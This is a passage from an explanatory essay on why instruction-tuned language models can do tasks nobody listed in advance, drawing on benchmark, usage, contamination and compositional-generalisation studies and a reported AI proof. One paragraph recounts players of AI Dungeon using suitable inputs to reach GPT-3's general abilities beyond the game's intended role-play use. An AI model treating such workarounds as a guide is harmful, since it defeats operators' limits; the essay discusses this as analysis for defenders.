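These results are compatible with Sadrieh's. The first two results measured whether a model repeated its answer, which it can do even when the answer is wrong. The reworded dilemmas were also checked to confirm that they kept the original meaning and every constraint, which a hurried user's wording might not do. A model that is steady under rewording can still react to other changes in presentation. In the survey research, reversing the order of the answers to one question moved one model's choices by about 10.6 points, compared with 4.4 for people. Careful paraphrasing now seems to matter little for many tasks, but it would be rash to assume this for an untested task.

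### How reliable the best models are now

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the questions form 136 families of four: an original and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout.

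The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. With several attempts, they succeeded at least once on every family. But when Kelly and colleagues required them to be right on every attempt and every variant, the average fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, and the lowest of the five scored 80.5%. Among weaker models, the difference between succeeding once and succeeding consistently was as large as 80 points.

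Part of this fall is simple arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time and makes random mistakes will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89). The questions are also harder for models than easy questions usually are, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts. Of the wrong answers, 73% were on visual perception, so most of the remaining errors come from seeing rather than from reading instructions. This is a very large improvement on 2021, when a new wording could lower GPT-3's accuracy to chance. But a model may still handle a request correctly and then fail on a close variant, which matters to anyone who has tested its behaviour on only one version.

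### No list of permitted tasks

The junk-mail filter of 1998 could do only one task, though it sometimes made mistakes. Instruction tuning aims to produce models that can do tasks they were not trained on. Wei and colleagues therefore judged their method by how well the model did tasks they had kept out of its training. The better the method worked, the less anyone could learn from the training data about what users might get the model to do.

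FLAN already showed this on a small scale. None of its twelve clusters was about rewriting sentences to order. Yet when the researchers gave it a sentence about John reading their paper and asked it to change the verb to "eat" and the subject to Noam Chomsky, it replied that Noam Chomsky was eating the paper. But it failed at tasks that seem easier. It couldn't return the second word of a sentence, and when they asked it to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question instead. The researchers discovered these successes and failures by testing the model, and nobody could have predicted them by reading through the 62 datasets.

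An operator could in principle refuse every request that doesn't resemble a task in the training data. That would stop some attacks, but it would also block ordinary use, because the purpose of instruction tuning is to let models perform new tasks.

Leaving harmful tasks out of the tuning doesn't solve this either. Sanh and colleagues sensibly excluded datasets with potentially harmful content, but a model that can do tasks missing from its training may be able to do harmful ones as well. It needs some training or rule to make it refuse a request, and none of FLAN's clusters taught refusal. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which appeared in 2022, was also trained on people's judgements of the model's answers. These judgements can count against a harmful answer, but they too cover only the requests that somebody thought to include, and the model has to generalise to the rest.

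Wei and colleagues noted in 2021 that instruction-tuned models may take less data and expertise to use, which could increase both the benefits and the risks. Someone with a harmful purpose can ask such a model for what they want, whereas the older methods required them to collect examples and train a program, or at least know how to phrase a prompt as web text.

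## 2022 to 2026: requests that nobody listed in advance

By 2022, a company that trained large language models could forecast fairly accurately how well its next model would predict text, but not which tasks the model would be able to do or what people would ask it for. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, which was developing such models itself, argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that this combination sets large models apart from earlier software and makes their effects hard to anticipate.

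### Predictable averages, unpredictable abilities

The quantity that companies can forecast is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, averaged over a broad collection of text. As models grow, the loss falls along a curve of roughly this form:

loss ≈ (c / x)^α

Here x can be the number of parameters or the amount of training text or computation, and c and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. Every tenfold increase in x multiplies the loss by the same factor, so a company can predict the loss of a model it has not built yet. The three quantities have to grow together, because a larger model improves little if it has too little text to learn from. Ganguli and colleagues thought this regularity explained much of the rush to build large models. A company could work out beforehand what an improvement would cost, which is unusual in research.

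But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any one task makes up a tiny part of it. The paper compares this to the weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than a particular day. Its clearest example is three-digit addition, where versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Tests of only the small versions would have given little reason to expect that a larger one could add.

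Some of that jump may come from the scoring, since a sum counts as wrong if any digit is wrong. Suppose the answer has three digits and the model gets each one right independently. If its accuracy per digit rose from 20% to 43% to 93%, the share of sums it got entirely right would rise from 0.8% to 8% to 80%, so fairly steady improvement on digits would look sudden on sums. OpenAI also trained no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so we can't see how accuracy changed between those sizes. Still, a person who needs a total has no use for two correct digits out of three, so for practical purposes the ability did arrive abruptly.

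Other models showed similar jumps. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%, while the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%. A family of Google models improved very slowly at writing programs over a hundredfold increase in size, but then the share of correct programs rose from 6% to 13% when the size roughly doubled, from 68 to 138 billion parameters.

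Performance on some other tasks improves smoothly with model size. Ganguli and colleagues also had models predict how people would rate films on a scale of 1 to 5. Each prompt gave a person's age, gender, occupation and earlier ratings, then named another film. The typical error fell steadily from 1.06 points for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest. Predicting each film's average rating gave an error of 0.98, and the best specialised system had an error of 0.82. Extrapolating the trend, the researchers estimated that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match that system, which made this a poor way to build a film recommender. A developer can therefore sometimes forecast a specific ability, provided somebody has thought of measuring it.

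### An ability nobody was looking for

To show what might go unmeasured, the researchers chose a task they believed no language model should do, predicting whether a defendant would commit another crime. They used records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The records included risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that makes such predictions, and showed who had actually reoffended. The news organisation ProPublica had already used these records to argue that the scores were inaccurate and racially biased.

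Each prompt described one defendant's sex, age, current charge, previous convictions and juvenile record in ordinary sentences, and asked whether this person would commit another crime within two years. The wording came from an earlier experiment with human volunteers, most of whom knew little about criminal justice and who were about as inaccurate and biased as COMPAS. Ganguli and colleagues put 50 other cases with known outcomes before each question and compared the probabilities that the model gave to "Yes" and "No". They ran the experiment with and without the defendant's race in the description.

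Accuracy rose with model size. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly predicted a new crime 1.92 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. For the largest language model, the ratio was 1.5 when the prompt left out race and 2.21 when it included race. The researchers warn that such crime records contain many errors and that other measures of fairness can give different results. They found no clear trend with model size in one such measure, the ratio of overall accuracy between the two groups.

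Nobody had trained these models to assess defendants. The 50 examples make this a few-shot test, and the model may have learned some of the bias from them as well as the format. But anyone with access to a model and a few dozen old cases could have done the same. A developer checking a new model for dangerous abilities could easily have left this one off the list, and tests on smaller models would have shown little sign of it.

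A developer can try to avoid such surprises by offering a model for only one purpose. In 2020 the text adventure game AI Dungeon, which had started out on GPT-2, added a version of GPT-3 further trained on fantasy role-play. Players found that suitable inputs could get it to discuss any subject, so the game in effect gave them general access to GPT-3. This access was imperfect because, as the game's creator Nick Walton pointed out, the older GPT-2 wrote the first reply to any custom prompt. The extra training had changed what the model usually did, but players could still reach its other abilities, whereas the junk-mail filter of 1998 had none beyond its one task.

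Knowing the request is not enough to predict what the model will write. When Ganguli and colleagues asked an assistant to say something offensive, it listed offensive things that other AI systems had supposedly done, and got some of the facts wrong. They acknowledged that programs with open-ended inputs and outputs had existed for decades, but thought that how much the models could do and the range of subjects they covered were new.

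The researchers picked these examples to make a point, so they show that surprises happen but not how common they are. They also don't show whether users ask for varied things, since people might use a tool that can do almost anything mainly to write emails.

### What people ask for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this question, partly supports that suspicion. It covers consumer use of ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time around 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. An automated system sorted a representative sample of conversations by topic. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of them. Computer programming, which gets a lot of public attention, made up a relatively small share.

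Outside researchers have since found a similar pattern in a different group of users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in a paper also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their complete ChatGPT histories, 202,590 conversations in all. When they applied OpenAI's list of 24 topics, the same three broad groups were the most common, together making up 72% of conversations. The proportions changed over time. In Brazil, writing briefly exceeded 40% of conversations early on and then fell sharply.

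So an operator can predict the general mix of topics reasonably well, but a single topic can cover many tasks. "Seeking information" includes questions about symptoms, celebrities and the law. To find what the list of topics obscured, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also used a program to group each country's conversations by similarity, without fixed categories. The program began with 500 small groups per country and merged them into 36 to 53 topics.

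The countries then looked less alike. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest topic in Pakistan, with 7.2% of conversations, and current affairs came second in Nigeria, with 7.0%. Feelings and self-reflection were among the five largest topics in Brazil but outside the top fifteen everywhere else. Advice on earning money online was in the top five in India and Pakistan, though this may be because the researchers recruited people through a website for paid online tasks.

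Individual conversations showed still more variety. One user in Brazil pasted in a verse of scripture, asked for an explanation, and then described preparing for a religious role and having a health condition that made the role hard to fulfil. A program might reasonably label this conversation "religion", which would not tell an operator what kind of help the user wanted. The researcher who read 100 such personal conversations from each country found that in nearly all of them the user asked for information or advice, or set a task, and that the request depended on what the user had disclosed.

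Both studies miss some of the requests that would matter most here. Chatterji and colleagues covered only the consumer product, and outsiders cannot re-examine the conversations because OpenAI released only summary statistics. The second study relied on volunteers who shared their histories, and two thirds of them were men. Its grouping method also left 5% to 9% of conversations in each country without a topic. These were typically very short, off-topic, in several languages or full of code, and may include some of the strangest requests.

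The variety within a single topic can be enormous. How-to advice accounts for about 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations. For *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) searched 980,000 web pages for step-by-step instructions and extracted 351,162 procedures from about 189,000 websites. One explains how to sell a share of a jointly owned apartment, in that case by notifying the co-owners and waiting 30 days. Another explains how to make glazed nuts in a slow cooker. These procedures come from web pages, not from user requests, and some may well be nearly the same. But the researchers discarded procedures with fewer than five steps or more than fifteen, as well as instructions for using software menus, so the web contains many more than they kept.

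### The long tail in programmers' prompts

Software also sends requests to language models, and the wording of these requests is sometimes public. *Prompts in the Wild* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2026) collects 57,640 different prompts that programmers had written into code on the software-sharing site GitHub. These might be more uniform than chat, since a programmer usually writes a prompt for a particular job and then reuses it.

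A language model labelled each prompt with one or more tasks. The four most common tasks cover over 48% of the data. Counts fall quickly after that, and some tasks appear fewer than ten times. The table gives examples of common, moderately common and rare tasks.

| Task label | Number of prompts |
|---|---|
| Question answering | 14,176 |
| General text generation | 11,359 |
| Information extraction | 6,764 |
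| Summarization | 6,496 |
| Ranking | 428 |
| Diagnosis | 228 |
| Game strategy | 10 |
| Knowledge management | 9 |
| Data management | 6 |
| Policy generation | 3 |

The true tail of rare tasks is probably somewhat longer. When Basmov and colleagues checked 139 task labels by hand, 14 were wrong, and in seven of those the model had chosen a common task, such as question answering, instead of a rarer one. The procedure for grouping labels also moved very small groups into "other". Four of the errors could instead make the tail look longer, because the model had invented a task that the prompt did not support.

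Subject matter has a similar distribution. Among the prompts whose field they could identify, the researchers found 77 fields, from education (4,182 prompts) to politics (three). Question answering occurred in all 77, and even game strategy occurred in four. Besides English, the prompts mention 151 languages and dialects, including Ottoman Turkish and Toki Pona, an invented language with a tiny vocabulary.

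Many requests are unusual combinations of ordinary parts. The average prompt contained 2.28 constraints, such as a length limit or a required format. Nearly 14% had five or more, and one had 155. Two requests for a summary would get the same task label even if one programmer wants three sentences for a customer and the other wants a table of dates with no commentary.

The collection doesn't record how often each prompt is used. One template, for answering a question from a supplied document, has gaps for both the question and the document. It turned up 580 times, and the researchers counted it once for their analysis. Among prompts that contained a question or main task, about 70% left it for the program to fill in later. The programmers wrote the surrounding instructions without knowing exactly what the model would have to do, and the real questions are missing from the data. The researchers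 also searched only public Python code, for two popular ways of calling a model, and did not set out to study conversations or multi-step agents.

### Requests that fit no category

In two other collections, a large share of requests fall outside the named categories. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had made public through share links. Seeking information was the largest group of requests, averaging 39.6% across the five services, but "other or unknown" came second, at 19.0%.

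Some of that 19% may be ordinary requests that the sorting model failed to place, so the figure is not a reliable measure of how many requests were truly novel. The model was fairly small, with 8 billion parameters. On 100 English messages that people had also labelled, it agreed with them 82% of the time, and nobody measured its accuracy in the other 94 languages.

The mix of requests also depended on the service. Seeking information made up 63.3% of requests on Perplexity, which presents itself as a search tool, and 34.2% on ChatGPT, so an operator can't assume that another company's figures apply to its own service. The comparison is rough, since ChatGPT supplied more than 70% of the conversations and Claude less than 1%.

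People also choose which conversations to share, and someone who has just asked for help with a fraud is unlikely to publish the link. Yan and colleagues found that an automatic filter flagged 2.9% of users' messages as toxic, compared with 6.05% in WildChat, an earlier collection from people who agreed to be recorded in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. The conversations people don't share are probably the ones that matter most for research on malicious inputs.

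Even within a single line of work, many requests don't fit a short list of purposes. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected more than 229,000 prompts that software developers had typed to coding agents, which are models that can read files, edit them and run commands. They sorted the prompts into seven named purposes and "other". The largest share, 31.5%, fell under "other". The most common named purpose was understanding existing code (18.2%), followed by operating the version-control system Git (12.6%), then writing new code and debugging (12.1% each).

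The remainder again has several possible explanations. The labelling model saw each prompt without the rest of the conversation, and a reply like "yes, do the second one" has no clear purpose on its own. The list was also short. But the remainder does suggest that even people who know a field well struggle to list in advance what its members will ask for. The developers had all chosen to install a logging tool and work in public, so the data provides little evidence about company code or people who prefer to keep their instructions private.

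The open-endedness has larger consequences with an agent than with a chatbot. More than 45% of the agents' actions in Baumann and colleagues' data were commands to the computer's operating system, which can copy, change or delete files. A user who asks an agent to fix a bug may never have listed those commands, and leaves the agent to choose them.

### Familiar topics and unfamiliar tasks

If three topics cover nearly 80% of conversations, and four tasks cover almost half of the prompts in code, then most use looks fairly routine. That helps defenders plan, because a company can test its model thoroughly on the common tasks and notice if the mix changes suddenly.

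The categories in these studies are much less useful for judging a particular request. They describe what a request is about or what form the answer should take, and none was designed to separate good purposes from bad ones. A thank-you letter and a letter that impersonates a bank are both writing, and a question about medicine doses may come from a worried parent or a poisoner. A detector that identified the topic of every message correctly would still have to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topic.

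The rare tasks also matter because these services are so large. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025. If one user in 100,000 made a certain kind of request in a given week, that would be 7,000 people. A company that blocked everything outside the common categories would turn away many such groups, most of them presumably harmless.

The evidence for variety is weaker because the number of requests that seem rare depends on how finely researchers divide them. Almost all requests look familiar when sorted into 24 topics, but almost all look new if every combination of task, subject, language and constraints gets its own category. No dataset can settle which division is correct, but 24 topics are clearly too few for a detector, because harmless and harmful requests fall into the same topic.

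None of these studies estimates the base rate of malicious inputs. The closest figure is the one for toxic messages in ShareChat, but it can include users who swear while asking a model to fix a spreadsheet and miss polite users who are planning a fraud.

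## 2023 to 2026: how new the unseen tasks are

The variety of requests would be less of a problem for defenders if a model could do only the tasks it had practised in training, because its training text would then amount to a very long list of everything it could do. The FLAN tests could not settle whether models are limited in this way, because Google had withheld task clusters from instruction tuning but not from pre-training. From 2023 on, several groups of researchers tried to find out how many "unseen" tasks were really unseen, and what models can do with those that are.

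### Practice examples in the training text

Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, distinguish two ways in which training text can spoil a test. In test-data contamination, the text contains the test's own questions and answers. In task contamination, it contains other examples of the same task. This is a problem for zero-shot scores, which are supposed to show what a model can do without having seen examples of the task.

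T0's developers had already looked for leaked test questions by searching the pre-training text for long passages that also occurred in their tests, as they report in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. They found matches for 9.12% of the examples in HellaSwag, the test of choosing endings. This could be a problem, because the correct ending comes from the same web page as the beginning. They found almost no matches for the statements that a model has to judge in the inference test ANLI. But this kind of search can't rule out task contamination, because a practice example may share no wording with the test.

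Li and Flanigan first tested 12 models, five from OpenAI's GPT-3 series and seven with public parameters, on 16 datasets in which a model chooses from a fixed set of labels. This gave 192 pairs of a model and a dataset. In 136 pairs, the dataset came out before the developers collected the model's training text, so that text could have included examples from the dataset. In the other 56, it came out afterwards. For each pair, they checked whether the model beat a majority guess, which always gives the dataset's most common label. If 60% of the film reviews in a dataset are positive, always answering "positive" gets 60% right. Models beat the majority guess significantly more often on datasets released before the model's training text was collected, both with and without examples in the prompt.

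The researchers left out tasks that language models were known to find difficult, in case the newer datasets were simply harder. They also found that a dataset's age had practically no relation to how well an ordinary fine-tuned model did on it (R² = 0.001). This largely answers the concern about difficulty, but dates alone can't show that a model was trained on a task, so they also looked for direct evidence.

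They first searched the training data. Because they had to check the results by hand, they could do this only for the small tuning sets of Alpaca and Vicuna, two models made by further training Meta's LLaMA. Vicuna's tuning data contained 33 examples of the inference test RTE, and Vicuna scored 10.6% higher on it than LLaMA. Alpaca's contained eight examples of sorting film reviews, and its score on that task was 14.6% higher than LLaMA's. These gains are not convincing evidence that the examples raised the scores, because scores changed even more on some tasks where the search found no examples. Alpaca gained 24.2% on one of those tasks, and Vicuna lost 23.2% on another.

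Next, Li and Flanigan asked the models to write training examples for each dataset. OpenAI's earliest instruction-tuned model did so for three of the 16 datasets, the next for seven, and the last two for 13 each. Their zero-shot scores rose along with these counts. But the researchers accepted any example of the task, even if it wasn't from the dataset, and a model that understands a task may be able to make one up. The method also failed to detect the film reviews in Alpaca's tuning data.

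The best direct evidence comes from Spider, a dataset in which the model turns an English question into a database query. Li and Flanigan left the names of the database's tables and columns out of the prompt. A model that still wrote the exact query in the dataset had almost certainly been trained on it. Models that produced more exact matches also did better on the task when the prompt included the names, with a correlation of 0.88. But a stronger model may both memorize more and write better queries, and Li and Flanigan say they cannot tell how much of the improvement came from contamination.

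They also considered whether instruction tuning could explain the rise in OpenAI's scores. They thought it could not, because between two successive versions accuracy went up on datasets from before 2021 and down on later ones. A general improvement in following instructions should have raised accuracy on both.

The paper's most striking result comes from 51 pairs of a model and a dataset in which the dataset came out too late to be in the training text and the model could not produce any examples of the task. The model beat the majority guess by a statistically significant margin in only one of these pairs. This doesn't establish that zero-shot ability disappears once contamination is impossible, because the result depends on which models are in the pairs. Going by the dates in the paper, 44 of the pairs involve the seven public models or the two earliest versions of GPT-3, and the public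 models mostly scored close to the majority guess on old datasets too. Only seven pairs involve OpenAI's three later models, which is very little evidence about the models people were using by 2023. All 12 models are also now more than three years old.

Contamination was real, and it probably inflated many published scores by an unknown amount. But a defender can't use it to list a model's abilities. Even if a model could do only the tasks it had been trained on, an operator would need to know which tasks those were, and Li and Flanigan could search only two small tuning sets, with uncertain results.

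### Rare concepts in captioned pictures

A second challenge to the term "zero-shot" came from research on image models. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studied 34 models trained on captioned images. Ten were CLIP models, which match pictures with descriptions, and 24 generated pictures from text. None was a text-only language model, so the results apply to chatbots only by analogy.

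To sort pictures with CLIP, an operator writes descriptions such as "A photo of a goldfish", and the model chooses the one that best fits each picture. People call this zero-shot because the operator supplies no labelled pictures. But the training collections in the study had between 3 million and 400 million captioned images. Some of those show a goldfish and have the word in the caption, so recognising a goldfish would not count as zero-shot in the older sense of the term.

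The researchers drew up a list of 4,029 concepts from 27 tests, including objects, scenes and activities such as brushing teeth. For each concept they counted the training images whose caption mentioned it and in which a tagging program also found it. They required both because captions are unreliable. In one collection, 36% of the captions had no listed concept in common with their picture. They then compared these counts with the models' performance and found a relation of roughly this form:

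score ≈ a + b × log(number of training images showing the concept)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the test. If going from 100 training images of something to 1,000 raises accuracy by ten points, another ten points would take 10,000 images, and the next ten would take 100,000. The phrase "exponential data" in the title refers to this growth.

Near-copies of the test images in the training data do not seem to fully explain why models do better on common concepts. Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a collection of 200 million and trained a model on the rest. Its scores fell substantially, but it still did better on concepts that appeared more often in its training data. So did models trained on 30 million computer-generated images with artificial captions, where the mix of concepts was deliberately different from that of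 the web.

More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in the training collections. The researchers picked 290 of the rarest, such as eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, and built a new test from 130,000 pictures of them. The 40 CLIP models they tested scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard test of 1,000 kinds of object. Some of that gap may be unrelated to rarity, since small brown snakes, for example, are hard to tell apart. Among the larger models, the gap was smaller for more accurate ones, as each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

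Udandarao and colleagues cite similar findings for language models answering questions and working with numbers. The accidental translations in PaLM's training text fit the same pattern. But a task can be new even if every concept in it is common. Perhaps nobody has ever asked for a rhyming apology to a landlord that mentions three kinds of cheese, even though rhymes, apologies, landlords and cheeses are all common. Counting concepts can show whether a model's training data included each one, but not whether the model can combine them.

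### New tasks from familiar steps

Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, proved that combining can take a learner a very long way. Their theorem covers tasks that consist of T steps, where each step is one of D possible operations. Suppose that a task is to translate a word four times in a row, each time into one of 20 languages. Then D = 20 and T = 4, and the number of different tasks is

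D^T = 20⁴ = 160,000.

According to the theorem, it can be enough to train on about

D × ln(100DT) = 20 × ln(8,000) ≈ 180

of them, chosen at random. With that many training tasks, there is a learning method that will work out a new task correctly at least 98% of the time.

The number is so small because the learner only has to meet each of the 20 languages at least once in each of the four positions, which makes 80 cases, rather than every combination. A random task has a 1 in 20 chance of using, say, Dutch in the third position, so the chance that none of 180 tasks does so is 0.95¹⁸⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. Added up over all 80 cases, the chance that any is missing is less than 1%. The theorem allows another 1% for mistakes in working out the new task.

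The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Every task has the same number of steps, and each step comes from a finite list.
- The training examples show the result of every step as well as the final answer.
- The training tasks are a random sample of all the tasks, and the learner gets as many examples of each as it needs.
- Any two operations at the same step give results that differ by at least some minimum amount, c, so that examples can tell them apart.
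- The learner also gets examples of the new task, at least 2 × ln(100 × T × number of training tasks) / c² of them.

With c = 1/2, the value in one of the paper's applications, the last formula gives about 90 examples for the translation chains. The result is therefore about few-shot learning with a fairly large number of shots, not strict zero-shot learning. An instruction such as "translate this into Dutch, then into Greek" might replace the examples by naming the steps, but the theorem doesn't cover that. The theorem also proves only that a suitable method exists, not that a language model would learn that way.

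The researchers tested this by training small networks of the same general type as GPT. In one test, the input was a row of 15 digits, each 0 or 1. Each task had a secret set of positions in the row, and the answer was 1 if the digits in those positions contained an odd number of ones. With seven secret positions, there are 6,435 possible tasks. A network trained on about 122 of them got more than 95% right on tasks it had not trained on, after seeing examples of each. It did this by writing out a running result after each secret position. In a simpler version with ten digits and two secret positions, networks that gave only the final answer did barely better than chance on new tasks, no matter how many tasks they had trained on.

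Other kinds of task gave similar results. After training on a few hundred chains of additions and multiplications, a network could handle a family of more than 33 million such chains. For translation chains, the number of training tasks had to grow in proportion to the length of the chain, which is a little worse than the theorem predicts, perhaps because an early mistake makes the later steps wrong.

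Which tasks the network trained on mattered more than how many. Abedsoltan and colleagues trained networks on tasks with ten digits and three secret positions, listed in order. When they left out every task in which both the fourth and sixth digits were secret, the network got 96.2% right on the missing tasks. When they instead left out every task whose second secret position was the fifth digit, it got 45.6%, no better than guessing. The network could handle a new combination of positions as long as its training had included each position in the same place in the order.

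For a company, this arithmetic means that a model trained on 180 translation chains could leave it with 160,000 to test.

### Where combination breaks down

Other experiments from the same year had very different results. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, examined chain-of-thought, a technique in which models write out their reasoning step by step. They built a miniature language with short strings of letters as its texts and two operations. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which gives PPLEA. They trained networks from scratch on pairs of operations, so they knew exactly what each network had been trained on.

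A network got everything right on combinations of operations it had been trained on. When it was trained on three of the four possible pairs and tested on the fourth, its written steps were correct every time, but only 0.01% of its final answers were. It got nothing right when the test included an operation missing from training. A network trained on the two operations in one order and tested on them in the other got every answer right, because the order doesn't affect the result, but all its written steps were wrong. The quality of the written steps therefore didn't reliably show whether the network could do the task.

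Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound on a model's expected error on new inputs:

error on new inputs ≤ error in training + 2B × (difference between new inputs and training data) + a term that shrinks as the training data grows

Here B is the largest possible error on one input. The bound guarantees good performance when the new inputs resemble the old ones. It doesn't show that a model must fail when they differ, because it is only an upper limit on the error. The evidence for failure comes from the experiments.

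These results don't contradict the theorem about translation chains, but they show how little it guarantees. In the test with three practised pairs, each operation had appeared in each position, which is the coverage that the proof relies on, and the network still failed. The most likely reason is that three pairs are few enough to memorise. The networks that succeeded on rows of digits had over a hundred tasks to fit, and learning a general rule was probably easier than memorising them all. Zhao and colleagues also found that the network quickly learned the new combination after further training in which only about 0.015% of the data showed it. A model may therefore need very little extra training to do a task that it fails today.

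Their networks ranged from 62,000 parameters to 3 billion. They found similar trends when they further trained two existing models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They acknowledge that strings of letters lack the ambiguity and richness of ordinary language, and that nobody outside the large companies can measure how far a real request is from those companies' training data.

*Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training a network on one combination of functions can greatly improve its predictions on a new combination. Two networks were trained to continue a curve from sample points in the prompt. Both were trained on four simple waves, the first also on a fifth wave, and the second also on the sum of two of the four. They were then tested on the sum of all four waves, which was new to both. After more than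 30 sample points, the average squared error was 0.184 for the first network and 0.0007 for the second. The first network had learned all the parts but had never been trained to add any together. Pre-training on a large amount of text did not solve the problem, as a pre-trained Llama 3 model had the same difficulty with a kind of problem it had not been trained on.

Whether a combination counts as new also depends on the definition. One program might keep only the vowels in a string and then find the most common letter. Another might find the most common letter and then keep it if it is a vowel. The two give the same result whenever the string's most common letter is a vowel. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* that small networks trained only on final answers relied heavily on such overlaps. The networks got 70% right on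 new sequences of six operations when every sequence had an equivalent in training, and 4% when none did. The researchers counted two sequences as equivalent even if they agreed on only 1% of inputs, so the 4% applies to sequences that were new in a very strict sense.

Networks trained on the intermediate steps did much better. The researchers made up operations that replace each letter with another according to a random table, so that practically no two sequences of operations have the same effect. On new sequences of the same length, networks trained on final answers got nothing right, while those trained on the steps were almost perfect. But the networks trained on the steps also did worse when operations appeared in positions where they had been rare in training, much as in the experiment with the missing fifth digit.

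In a more realistic test, Pruthi and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model predict the output of short computer programs. Its accuracy improved substantially after further training on other programs that did the same job, but only slightly after training on programs that did different jobs. The researchers propose calling a combination unseen only if it does something that no training combination does. By that standard, many requests that look unusual are not new. For example, summarising a letter and then translating the summary is nearly the same task as translating the letter and then summarising it.

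All these experiments use small models or narrow tasks, and most use both. The large assistants of 2026 have been trained on far more combinations, and they routinely write out intermediate steps, as the small networks did when they performed best. These are reasons to expect the assistants to combine familiar steps well, but that expectation is an inference rather than a measured result.

### An answer that was not in the training text

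Unsolved mathematical problems avoid contamination, because no training text can contain their solutions. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem that an internal version of its model Claude had found.

The problem concerns linear operators, which move the points of a space in a way that preserves addition and scaling. If we rotate three-dimensional space, the points on the axis stay on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace. The whole space and the single point zero don't count. With complex numbers, every linear operator on a space of two or more finite dimensions has an invariant subspace. The question was whether the same holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, which still has lengths and angles, for every operator that stretches lengths by at most some fixed factor. The subspace must also be closed, meaning that it includes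 its limit points.

*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, recounts the history. In 1954 Aronszajn and Smith proved that the answer is yes for an important class of operators, and in 1973 Lomonosov extended this to a larger one. In the 1980s Enflo and Read found operators with no invariant subspace in Banach spaces, which are more general than Hilbert spaces and need not have angles. The question remained open for Hilbert spaces. In 2013 Cowen and Gallardo announced a proof that the answer there was yes, but withdrew it after a gap was found within days. Enflo announced another proof of yes in 2023, but other mathematicians never accepted it.

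Claude's five-page paper answers the invariant subspace problem in the negative by constructing an operator whose only invariant subspaces are the zero subspace and the whole space. The website Go Check Yourself rebuilt the computer-readable version of the proof and ran it through three separate proof checkers, all of which accepted it (*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026). The site also confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces, not the Banach spaces for which Enflo and Read had already found counterexamples.

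A model that only repeated what it had read could not have produced this result. The published attempts on the general question in Hilbert space had argued that the answer was yes, the opposite of this result, so copying them would have led to a faulty proof. The result is also new by the definition that Pruthi and colleagues propose, because it does something that nothing in the training text did.

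The kind of task was familiar, however, since mathematical writing is full of theorems followed by proofs, and of counterexamples to plausible statements. On 5 November, while working on the problem, the model also read a construction from a result that OpenAI had obtained in October on a weaker version of the question. Both constructions build an operator out of blocks, but OpenAI's keeps the blocks apart, while Claude's couples copies of the same block through small disturbances. The model had its proof on 14 November. As far as one can tell from this account, it found a new way to join the pieces of a known construction, which is closer to combining familiar steps than to either memorising or starting from nothing.

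In May 2026, *Nature* published a similar assessment of AI mathematics in general. In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, Castelvecchi (2026) wrote that the systems were still mostly reworking techniques from the existing literature, but that mathematicians had begun to see glimpses of original thought in a few cases. The invariant subspace result is much stronger evidence of original thought than anyone had in May. But it is a single success, and Anthropic's paper doesn't show how often the same model fails on problems of this difficulty. The result also gives no reason to think that a model could do a kind of task that was entirely missing from its training.

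It does show that an unprecedented result can come from an ordinary request. People ask models to prove or disprove statements every day, and a detector screening this request would have found a standard question in standard vocabulary. The wording doesn't indicate whether the answer is in a textbook or the model will have to discover it.

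## 2018 to 2026: why an unfamiliar request is not a suspicious one

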